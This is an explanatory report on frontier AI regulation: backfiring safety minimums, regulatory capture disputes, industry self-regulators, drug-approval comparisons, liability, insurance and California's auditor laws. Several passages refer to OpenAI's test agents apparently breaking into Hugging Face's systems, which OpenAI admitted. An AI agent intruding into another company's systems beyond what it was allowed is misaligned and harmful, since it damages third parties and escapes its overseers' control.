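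Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies in this simple game receive part of the revenue, some weak safety minimum backfires. They also solved almost 50,000 cases of a game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety. Weak rules backfired there too when they fell mainly on the specialist.

### What a better rule does in the same model

The last row of the table shows that minimums for both companies can double the product's safety and raise both profits by a third. The companies can't achieve this on their own because neither can trust the other. If both promised to contribute 0.5, the generalist would go first, and the specialist could then break its promise and add only 0.25. The specialist would earn 0.31 instead of 0.25, and the generalist would be left with 0.125, less than it earned before. The law makes both promises enforceable. Laufer and colleagues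 suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Another of their examples has one generalist and three specialists in different fields. Setting a minimum safety level for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe and lowered total safety. Setting one for the generalist alone made all three slightly safer. Regulating everyone kept that improvement and also raised the safety of the least safe product.

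In this model, regulation is most likely to backfire when it governs how businesses use AI and leaves the underlying models alone, which is the approach that people who want light regulation often favor. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead regulate the frontier developer, which corresponds to the generalist in the model.

Tsoy's later model of a provider and its competing clients shows no such effect. Tsoy says Laufer and colleagues find one because they use a simplified formula for the cost of safety and do not directly model competition between clients or the bargaining process. The timing of the bargain probably matters a great deal. In the earlier model, the companies fix their revenue shares before anyone invests, so the generalist receives its share even if it leaves all the work to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests before negotiating its fee. If a strict standard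 forces clients to buy safety data, a provider that has already done some of the work saves them money and can charge for it.

Which model is closer to reality depends on the contracts AI companies sign. A developer that publishes its prices and charges every customer the same amount per word fits neither model very well. Both models assume perfect enforcement and use no data from real companies. They are a good reason to check who bears the duties in a proposed law, but they can't show that any existing law has reduced safety.

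### Regulatory capture

Rules can also go wrong because the regulated companies help to write them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. From 1938 to 1978, for example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and it didn't admit a single new major airline. Passengers paid higher fares as a result.

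On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups.

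Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said that Anthropic would have preferred a national standard and had supported SB 53 only because Congress was slow. He thought simple rules that spared start-ups would help the whole industry, and compared them to the labels on food and medicine. He also warned that without a little regulation now, there could later be the kind of restrictive reaction that had hurt nuclear power. Andreessen, by contrast, uses the nuclear industry as a warning against caution.

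A week later, Amodei (2025) said in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that he strongly agreed with Vice-President Vance about the need to maximise helpful uses of AI. The Decoder reported that he also defended SB 53 by saying it spared start-ups.

Amodei's policy essay of June 2026 went much further than SB 53. He proposed that outsiders test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. He modelled this on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, and suggested that either an agency or licensed private evaluators could do the testing. He also asked for protections against political favouritism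 and arbitrary decisions, which partly answers Tabarrok's concern about giving officials such power.

In August, Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The DMV issues driving licences in the US and is generally known for long queues. Sacks repeated that Anthropic was using fear to obtain strict rules that only it could easily follow, and that these rules would eliminate start-ups and open-source competitors.

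The FAA, Amodei's choice, gives established airlines less protection from competitors than the Civil Aeronautics Board did. The Board controlled entry and prices, so those airlines had a great deal to gain from influencing it. The FAA certifies aircraft and pilots, and a new airline that meets its standards doesn't have to show that the market needs another airline. Capture is still possible, since the FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. But Boeing got weaker safety checks, not protection from competitors. People who fear AI should worry about this kind of capture at least as much as the kind Sacks describes.

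### A regulator modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis's proposal gives industry a more direct role. He wants a body modelled on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers and is funded by them, to examine frontier models before their public release. *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) describes the proposal and notes that Mark Thomas had made a similar one in Lawfare.

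The idea spread quickly. Thomas published his version in April 2026 and Google adopted the structure in June, Lawfare reports. Hassabis published his own essay on 14 July. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he had spent months discussing the plan with the Trump administration and other developers, and hoped the body would be working by the end of the year. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite a Bloomberg report from 17 July that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

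Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) includes Sacks in its account of the proposal's reception, although he has generally opposed anything resembling a licence.

An industry body could hire experts at industry salaries and update its tests without waiting for Congress, which would help keep the rules from becoming outdated. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single broker can easily control it. But a frontier AI body would have only a handful of members, and each would pay a large part of its budget. They could agree on tests that they all expect to pass, or that a new competitor would find unusually hard. Federal supervisors would have to do much more than approve what the members had already decided.

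### How to tell capture from sincere concern

AI companies can be worried about safety and also self-interested. Max von Thun, European director of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, thinks many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". But he told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that OpenAI and Anthropic are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals and should not be allowed to form "a safety cartel". He prefers duties written by public authorities, such as the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

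Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, is suspicious of the timing of calls to slow down, because Chinese companies are undercutting American ones with models that anyone can download. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla that such open models were about four months behind the leading closed ones in September 2026. Loke thinks American developers have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety".

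The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in 1983 with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol when the shops were closed. When some of a law's supporters stand to profit from it, that is a good reason to read the details, though it doesn't prove that the law is bad.

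Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two motives:

- **When the concern began.** Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, years before he had a company to protect. This is good evidence that he is sincere about the danger, though not that every rule he proposes is free of self-interest.
- **Who else supports the rule.** If SB 53 mainly protected large developers, the others should have wanted it too. Yet Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, and OpenAI said only after it passed that it could "live with it", The Decoder reported. By July 2026, however, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all asking for similar federal rules, according to Axios, so this evidence no longer favours sincerity as clearly.
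- **What the company asks for in private.** Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let developers pay their own evaluators and overridden some state laws. That is the strongest evidence against the company, because it would have made the rules more comfortable for developers without making anyone safer.
- **How it reacts to amendments.** A company that cares about safety should accept a change that helps its competitors and leaves the protection intact, such as free public testing for smaller developers. A company that wants protection from competition should resist it.

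After a law takes effect, researchers could also check whether new developers still enter the market and whether serious incidents become rarer. If there were fewer competitors but just as many incidents or more, that would strongly suggest regulatory capture. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is too short for either comparison.

### Do size thresholds answer the charge?

Anthropic usually defends itself by saying that the rules it supports exempt small companies, and for SB 53 this defence is strong. The bill originally applied its heavier duties to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, and legislators raised the threshold to $500 million to satisfy opponents, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Anthropic earns far more than that, so the heavier duties apply to Anthropic but not to the start-ups that Sacks said it was harming.

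The defence works less well for Amodei's 2026 proposal, which sets a threshold for computing power but doesn't mention revenue. Training a model of a given size becomes cheaper as chips improve, so a threshold that covers five companies today could cover fifty in a few years unless someone raises it.

Thresholds also do little to help open models. If the government reverses a release, a developer that sells online access to its model can switch it off, but one that has let people download the model can't get it back. A rule that allows such reversals would therefore put much more pressure on companies that give their models away, however large they are. A start-up that builds its product on a free model could lose that model without being regulated itself. There may be a good safety reason for the added pressure, because people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded,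 but it is also what a company selling access to closed models would want.

Thresholds also carry a safety risk. An exemption based on revenue applies to a small company even if it cheaply trains a dangerous model. If lawmakers widen exemptions to avoid accusations of regulatory capture, the law may miss more developers.

### The comparison with drug approval

Critics of AI licensing often point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them in the United States. Since 1938 companies had needed to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also required them to prove that it worked.

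In 1973, Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied the effects of the 1962 law. He used earlier market trends to estimate how many new drugs would have reached the market without it. The actual number fell from about 40 a year to about 16 after the law passed, and he attributed the decline to the new requirement. He found little sign that the drugs approved after 1962 worked better than the earlier ones. He estimated that the law harmed patients about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all their medicines.

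Later research supports part of this. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had not yet introduced a similar requirement. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. So the law probably discouraged new drugs, but much of the decline would have happened anyway.

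Peltzman's claim that the market had already driven out useless drugs has held up less well. After 1962 the FDA reviewed the medicines it had approved under the old rules. By 1984 it had considered 3,443 products and judged 1,051 of them, about 30 per cent, ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for decades. If doctors couldn't tell that a drug didn't work, customers may find it just as hard to notice that a chatbot's advice is slightly worse than it should be.

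The comparison with AI is also weaker than it looks, because Peltzman studied a requirement that companies prove their drugs work. Most proposals for frontier AI would require tests for danger and leave customers to decide whether a model is useful. The closest equivalent in drug law is the older requirement that companies show their drugs are safe. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, used it to hold back thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

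Peltzman shows that regulation can cause deaths by depriving people of useful products, but he doesn't show that it makes products more dangerous. For AI, delaying a model makes people less safe mainly when the model would have protected them, for example by finding security flaws before criminals did.

The best level of caution depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how much evidence the FDA should demand for drugs against different diseases. They concluded that its usual standard was too strict for the deadliest diseases, whose patients have little to lose, and too lenient for milder ones. A failed cancer drug mainly harms people who agreed to take it, whereas a frontier model that helped to start an epidemic would harm people who had never used it. This justifies a stricter test for frontier models than the comparison with drugs suggests.

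Amodei expects the FDA to be too slow to keep up with rapid medical discovery. He notes that a typical drug takes seven or eight years to pass through the system. He wants the agency to accept computer simulations in place of some experiments once they prove reliable. A frontier AI model would be obsolete long before a review of that length ended.

But approval doesn't have to take so long. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster decisions saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. Olson (2008) found that faster reviews were followed by more reports of serious side effects. An AI regulator would also have to weigh speed against safety, and if it charged developers for the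 extra staff, it would rely on funding from the companies it regulates.

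## Can liability and insurance replace regulation?

Lawsuits can replace much of what a regulator does when an AI system harms someone who can prove it and the developer can pay. They are much less useful against harm that is hard to trace, and of very little use against a disaster that costs more than the developer is worth. Insurance could help with some large accidents, but probably only if the law requires developers to buy it.

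An approval agency can be slow, and the companies it oversees may capture it. Many opponents of licensing prefer courts for these reasons.

### The case for lawsuits

David Sacks argued in a post on 13 September 2026, quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had a selfish reason to be careful. He wrote that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. He added that unpredictable models already do worse in the market, so after the attack on Hugging Face it was good business to give up some power for reliability. Mark Zuckerberg likewise relies partly on the threat of lawsuits.

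This argument has strengths. A developer knows its own models better than any official does, and liability lets it look for the cheapest way to prevent harm. The developer can also release products without waiting for permission.

A court also needs an actual injury before it can award damages, whereas an agency that reviews models before release could demand changes for political reasons. On a podcast released on 7 November, Sacks predicted that a federal AI department would hold models back until companies addressed its concerns about "disinformation and misinformation", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). He was guessing about future officials, but his prediction explains why he trusts courts more.

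Liability makes a company pay for the harm it does to other people. The company in the earlier example bears only part of the harm it causes. If the law made it pay for the rest, it would spend the ideal amount on safety.

But liability is itself law, and judges and legislators decide who can sue, which losses count and whether a company can protect itself with a disclaimer. They also grant exemptions. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* lists COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media among the American innovations that the law has shielded from lawsuits.

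Anyone who says lawsuits are enough also has to say which liability rules they want. This matters for preemption because American product liability is mostly state law. A federal act that overrode state AI laws broadly enough to stop lawsuits would remove the deterrent Sacks relies on. Congress may also strengthen liability. Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, reports that Democrats plan to legislate on when AI companies are liable for harm.

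### Four conditions

A lawsuit deters a developer only if somebody can trace the harm to it, the victim can sue and win, the developer can pay, and the payment comes soon enough to affect its decisions. As a rough formula, the share of the harm that the developer bears is

share = traced × won × paid × timely

where each factor is between 0 and 1. If all four are 0.7, the share is only 0.24, so the developer bears less than a quarter of the harm even though each condition mostly holds. In the earlier example, a company in that position would spend about half the ideal amount on safety and cause twice as much harm.

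Courts can correct for some of this. If only one victim in four wins compensation, multiplying the damages by four restores the incentive. Class actions help people whose losses are too small to justify individual lawsuits. But neither remedy works on a company that has run out of money.

| Condition | Chatbot's bad advice | Agent's intrusion into another company | Mass-casualty event |
|---|---|---|---|
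| Traceable | If the user notices the mistake | If the developer shares its records | Doubtful when attackers use several tools |
| Victim can sue and win | Rarely worthwhile for small losses | Uncertain for purely financial losses | Uncertain when a criminal caused the harm |
| Developer can pay | Yes | Usually | Not if the event is large enough |
| Soon enough | Often | Perhaps | Probably not |

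In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because a chatbot on its website had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had to pay, not the company that built the chatbot. Most people wouldn't go to court over such a sum, and many never learn that a chatbot's advice was wrong.

Weak liability does the least damage when a product harms its own buyers, because a customer who notices the mistake can leave. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the economics of accidents and concludes that liability generally matters less in these cases than when a product harms strangers.

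An agent that breaks into another company harms a third party. Sacks's term "product liability" does not fit the attack on Hugging Face well, because American product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and OpenAI was still testing the agents. A victim would probably have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Even then, many American courts will not compensate financial losses if the negligence injured nobody and damaged no property.

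An intrusion is easy to trace when the developer admits its agents were responsible, as OpenAI did. The victim of a quieter intrusion might never find out whose agent was responsible. A duty to report such incidents would therefore make lawsuits more effective.

Sacks was thinking of an attacker who uses a developer's model. A court would have to decide whether the developer should pay damages for somebody else's crime, and that depends partly on whether the developer could have foreseen it. If the developer had run a test showing that the model is good at hacking, the victim could use the result as strong evidence that it could. A developer that fears lawsuits therefore has some reason not to run the test, unless a law requires it.

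The conditions are hardest to meet after a mass-casualty event. Suppose a group uses advice from several models to make and release a virus. Investigators may never find the group, let alone its conversations with each model. Even when everybody knows who is responsible, the courts can take decades. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and the Supreme Court did not settle the punitive damages until 2008. Investors would punish a developer much sooner, but its managers may still care more about next month's launch than about a trial in ten years.

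### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026. Constantin reports that it counts standalone software as a product and holds the software's maker strictly liable. Strict liability means that a victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

The directive covers products that reach the market after that date, and makers can't use their terms of service to escape it. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If a product is so complex that proving the defect or its role in the harm would be excessively difficult, a court can presume either one when the victim shows that it is likely. This should help with tracing harm to an AI model.

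However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A company whose systems an agent had broken into would get nothing. In most cases, a maker can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence may help developers of frontier models, which often surprise the people who built them.

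Constantin presents Europe as having already chosen what Sacks recommends. But the EU has added strict liability to the AI Act, whereas Sacks wants liability instead of an approval system.

American software companies have been much harder to sue. Hyperdimensional gives three reasons: most liability law deals with physical harm, lawyers have struggled to define what a careful programmer would do, and customers sign contracts in which the company disclaims liability. Even in cases about a product's design, American courts now usually weigh the design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to a negligence test than to strict liability.

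The same essay warns that lawsuits could halt the software industry's growth. People who dislike AI regulation because it slows innovation may dislike strong liability for the same reason.

American courts have started to hear cases about chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's decision. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had also killed himself sued OpenAI in California over the design of ChatGPT.

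Copyright owners have had more success. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That was about a third of its revenue for the year, so a lawsuit by people who aren't customers can hurt a frontier developer. But the authors had two advantages that the victims of a cyberattack lack. Copyright law lets a court award a fixed sum for each work without proof of financial loss, and the authors knew which books Anthropic had copied.

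### Disasters that cost more than the company is worth

In 1984, the Harvard economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation. He found that liability has an advantage because companies usually know more about their own risks than regulators do, and because courts cost little until somebody is hurt. He also found that regulation has an advantage because a company may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages. He concluded that using both is often best.

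*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines in more detail companies that can't pay in full for the harm they might cause. Such a company, called judgment-proof, will take too little care because it ignores losses beyond its own assets.

Suppose a precaution costs $100 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The precaution prevents an average of $1 billion of harm a year, ten times its cost. But a company with $50 billion to lose saves an average of only $50 million a year, so it won't pay for the precaution. A company with more than $100 billion to lose would. Liability can therefore motivate a very rich company to take cheap precautions even against a disaster it couldn't fully pay for.

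Trout used figures from mid-2025 to assess which AI developers could survive a $20 billion judgment. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft almost certainly could, while smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed new money from investors, who might have refused. Trout had expected the judgment-proof problem to be the industry's main distortion and was surprised to find that it was not.

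This finding is stronger now for Anthropic, which was worth around $1.3 trillion in late November 2026, up from about $60 billion in Trout's figures. BP survived costs of more than $65 billion after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, so a large company can pay much more than $20 billion.

But Trout chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, not because a catastrophe would cost that much. American regulators value a life at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would cost $1.3 trillion. That is Anthropic's entire market value, which would collapse after such a disaster. The largest developers could therefore pay the damages from a serious cyberattack but not from a pandemic.

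The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If a near miss had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster, the developer would pay an extra $1 billion while it still had the money. This addresses the judgment-proof problem, though a jury would struggle to estimate the odds. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, so if the near miss did $10 million of damage, courts might limit the award to less than $100 million. The proposal also works only if a near miss happens before the disaster.

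### How insurers can act as regulators

An insurer that has to pay for accidents wants to prevent them. It can inspect a company, charge less for better safeguards and refuse to cover reckless projects. It also charges a premium every year, so managers feel some of the cost of a distant disaster now.

However, an insured company has less to lose from an accident and may become careless, which economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect and companies were taking too little care to begin with. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. The company didn't fund the paper, but it would probably benefit from the law Trout recommends.

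Insurers have improved safety in some other industries. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. No driver would pay for this research alone, though it benefits them all.

The economist Judson Boomhower found that when Texas required oil and gas producers to post bonds or buy insurance against environmental damage, about 6 per cent of them left the industry immediately. Those that left tended to have poor environmental records, and pollution fell sharply afterwards. The largest producers did not change their output, which makes sense because they could already afford to pay for the damage. A similar rule for AI would probably affect small developers most.

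Nuclear power is a more mixed example. Operators already had liability insurance when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Operators then realised that an accident at one company could ruin all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, and a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. Plant owners must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the inspections affect their premiums.

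Trout calls this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but government regulators are an important part of it. The institute once got a plant owner's top executives fired by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke a plant's licence. Nuclear insurance has therefore worked alongside government licensing.

### Would insurance make frontier AI safer?

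Trout thinks it could, mainly by correcting problems other than the inability to pay. Besides the race between developers and the ease with which rivals can use each other's safety research, Trout worries that one careless developer could ruin the whole industry's reputation and that founders of young companies are often overconfident.

Trout's evidence includes reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This makes it plausible that companies invest too little in safety, but Trout doesn't measure the shortfall, and a survey of experts can't show how much investment would be enough.

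One of Trout's thought experiments is awkward for Sacks. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not run their companies differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. This is only a hunch, but executives who believe that winning the AI race will decide humanity's future may not worry much about being sued.

Trout recommends a law that requires frontier developers to insure against catastrophic accidents that harm people other than their customers. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover the major developers and could pay for shared safety research. The law would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer using one would in effect be insuring itself.

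A mutual insurer could set standards that no developer wants to adopt alone. But it would have few members, so it would face the same danger of capture as Demis Hassabis's proposed industry body. Insurers also normally set premiums from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes.

The limit on coverage can also leave a company with too little incentive to take precautions. If the company with $50 billion in the earlier example had to buy $20 billion of accurately priced insurance on top of its assets, the $100 million precaution would save it about $70 million. That is more than it would save without the insurance, but still less than the precaution costs, so the company wouldn't take it. Trout's law could make companies better prepared for medium-sized disasters, but the largest disasters would still exceed anything an insurer could cover.

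### What AI insurers cover and exclude

At the end of 2025, according to Trout, ordinary business insurance probably covered most of the small accidents that AI had caused so far:

| Type of insurance | What it might cover |
|---|---|
| Technology errors and omissions | Wrong information, faulty code or a mistaken transaction by a carelessly built agent |
| General liability | Injury or property damage by a physical product that contains AI |
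| Cyber | In unusual cases, a security hole or a worse data breach that the AI caused |

Few of these policies mentioned AI, so an insurer could dispute a claim, although courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favour. Insurers had also begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American insurance industry, was introducing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

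Other companies, including Munich Re, Chubb and start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo, were offering insurance for AI products. It covered small and medium accidents, mostly those affecting customers.

Existing policies almost certainly excluded war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limited the payment for each incident. Under a $5 million limit, for example, an insurer would pay no more than that for a data breach, even if it led to 50 lawsuits. Insurance therefore covered accidents that customers and courts already discourage, but mostly did not cover catastrophes.

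### California's private verifiers

California is trying a middle course in which private experts assess AI systems and courts may consider their findings. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 had passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which will assess the risks of AI systems. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer may pay one at normal market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The law doesn't require developers to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

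Earlier drafts of the bill would have given developers much more protection from liability. One version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions.

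Either provision would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. But victims would have found it harder to sue, and verifiers might have competed for clients by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that sold mortgage investments chose and paid the agencies that rated those investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

The final law avoids weakening liability, but it gives developers little reason to be audited. A good audit may help a developer in court, but a bad one would help the person suing it, and a careless developer can avoid being audited. Insurers could change this by charging audited companies less, and customers such as banks could refuse to buy unaudited models.

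AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without registering with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors can't check their own work or take on a client if another financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They must also say in each report what evidence they lacked and keep their records for ten years. The state can remove auditors from the register if they break the rules.

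These rules partly answer Sacks's complaint about evaluators with close ties to developers. An auditor can't assign someone to audit a company if that person worked on the same matter there in the previous 12 months. Nobody may negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft also banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the final law dropped that ban. An auditor who hopes to work for a frontier developer therefore still has a reason not to annoy it.

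AB 1405 covers only audits of compliance with state law, so it probably won't apply to most of METR's voluntary evaluations. It also gives auditors no right to see a developer's models or records. Trout doubted that a law like SB 813 was necessary, because private insurers were already starting to vouch for the quality of AI products. But an insurer that covers only small accidents has little reason to look for signs of a catastrophe, and neither California law requires anyone to do so.

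## How do AI safety researchers respond to calls for deregulation?

Most well-known AI safety researchers who have commented publicly want more regulation. But they disagree about which rules to ask for, how much to concede to opponents and whether to trust the companies that many of them work for. A minority think some rules, especially a long pause in AI development, would make AI more dangerous.

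### What surveys have found

Public statements come from people who chose to speak, so they are a poor guide to how common a view is. Surveys are a better guide, though the large ones cover AI researchers in general, not just those who work on safety.

Between August and October 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who had recently written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. It asked whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 56 per cent chose "not far enough", as did 58 per cent of the general public. The question didn't mention any particular rule, and Pew asked it before Trump returned to office.

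Researchers can want more regulation without wanting slower progress. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About 35 per cent preferred slower progress, 38 per cent preferred faster progress, and the rest preferred the current speed.

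A smaller survey of 51 experts focused on people who study AI risk and governance or work at AI companies. *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett's plan for developers to stop work together, cites the results. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that developers should test their models for dangerous abilities, and 93 per cent agreed that developers "should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected".

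The organisers of that survey chose whom to invite, and in 2023 they asked what companies should do, not what the law should require. David Sacks could agree with both statements, since he has told frightened developers to slow down voluntarily.

### Anger after the Paris summit

The Paris summit of February 2025, where Vance attacked excessive regulation, upset many safety researchers. But most of their published criticism was about the summit's joint declaration, which the United States also refused to sign.

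Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, said that the science required world leaders to take AI's risks much more seriously and that the summit had "missed this opportunity". Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) contrasts his reaction with the optimism of most executives and politicians there.

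Bengio had a personal reason to be disappointed with the Paris summit, because Transformer says the organisers pushed the report he had chaired into a side event. About 100 experts wrote that report, the first *International AI Safety Report*, with the support of more than 30 countries, including France. Transformer also says the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford called France "dangerously wrong" to dismiss the report.

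Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said some countries did not sign the declaration because it was weak (Davies, 2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*). He is partly right about Britain, which complained that the text did too little to address hard questions of national security. He is much less likely to be right about the United States, whose vice-president thought the world was worrying too much about safety.

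Some safety advocates were glad that the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit statement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, quotes a post in which Daniel Eth said the country should not sign a statement that sidestepped dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The Trump administration also opposed signing, but for opposite reasons.

Other researchers worried about different risks. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the declaration neglected harms people were already suffering, and that smaller countries lacked access to computing power. A writer for Tech Policy Press welcomed the move away from "speculative" risks, calling them a distraction from more urgent ones. So not everyone who wants AI regulation saw Paris as a defeat.

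Russell hasn't softened his views since then. At the next summit, in India, he told AFP that technology executives were in an "arms race" that could wipe out humanity, and he called on governments to stop it (Courthouse News, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). In February 2026 he said in Paris that tests of AI systems were producing "flashing warning signals" that should make policymakers act (The Star, *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says*, 2026).

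### Gary Marcus and David Sacks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and retired New York University professor, is best known for arguing that language models are less capable than their makers claim. He also campaigns for AI regulation, which makes him an ally of many safety researchers who disagree with him about how soon AI will become dangerous.

In June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models, people argued about who was to blame for the government's improvised response. Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, wrote that it was wrong to blame safety activists, because they had been asking for clear rules for years. He blamed people like Marc Andreessen, whose opposition to regulation, he argued, had prevented such rules. Marcus (2026) strongly agreed and added that Andreessen and Sacks had misled the government and left it unprepared.

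Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, supports part of this account. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he says the government was apparently caught by surprise and relied on legal powers not designed for frontier models. The rules activists had already won might not have helped, however. A federal copy of California's SB 53 would have given officials better information but no power to suspend a model.

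Marcus also challenges Sacks on China in *An open letter to David Sacks*. He accepts that Chinese developers are catching up but denies that American regulation is the cause. He wants the United States to consider working with China on AI instead of starting a new cold war. His point about regulation is well supported, since the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. It is much harder to know whether China would cooperate.

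### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI learned that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous.

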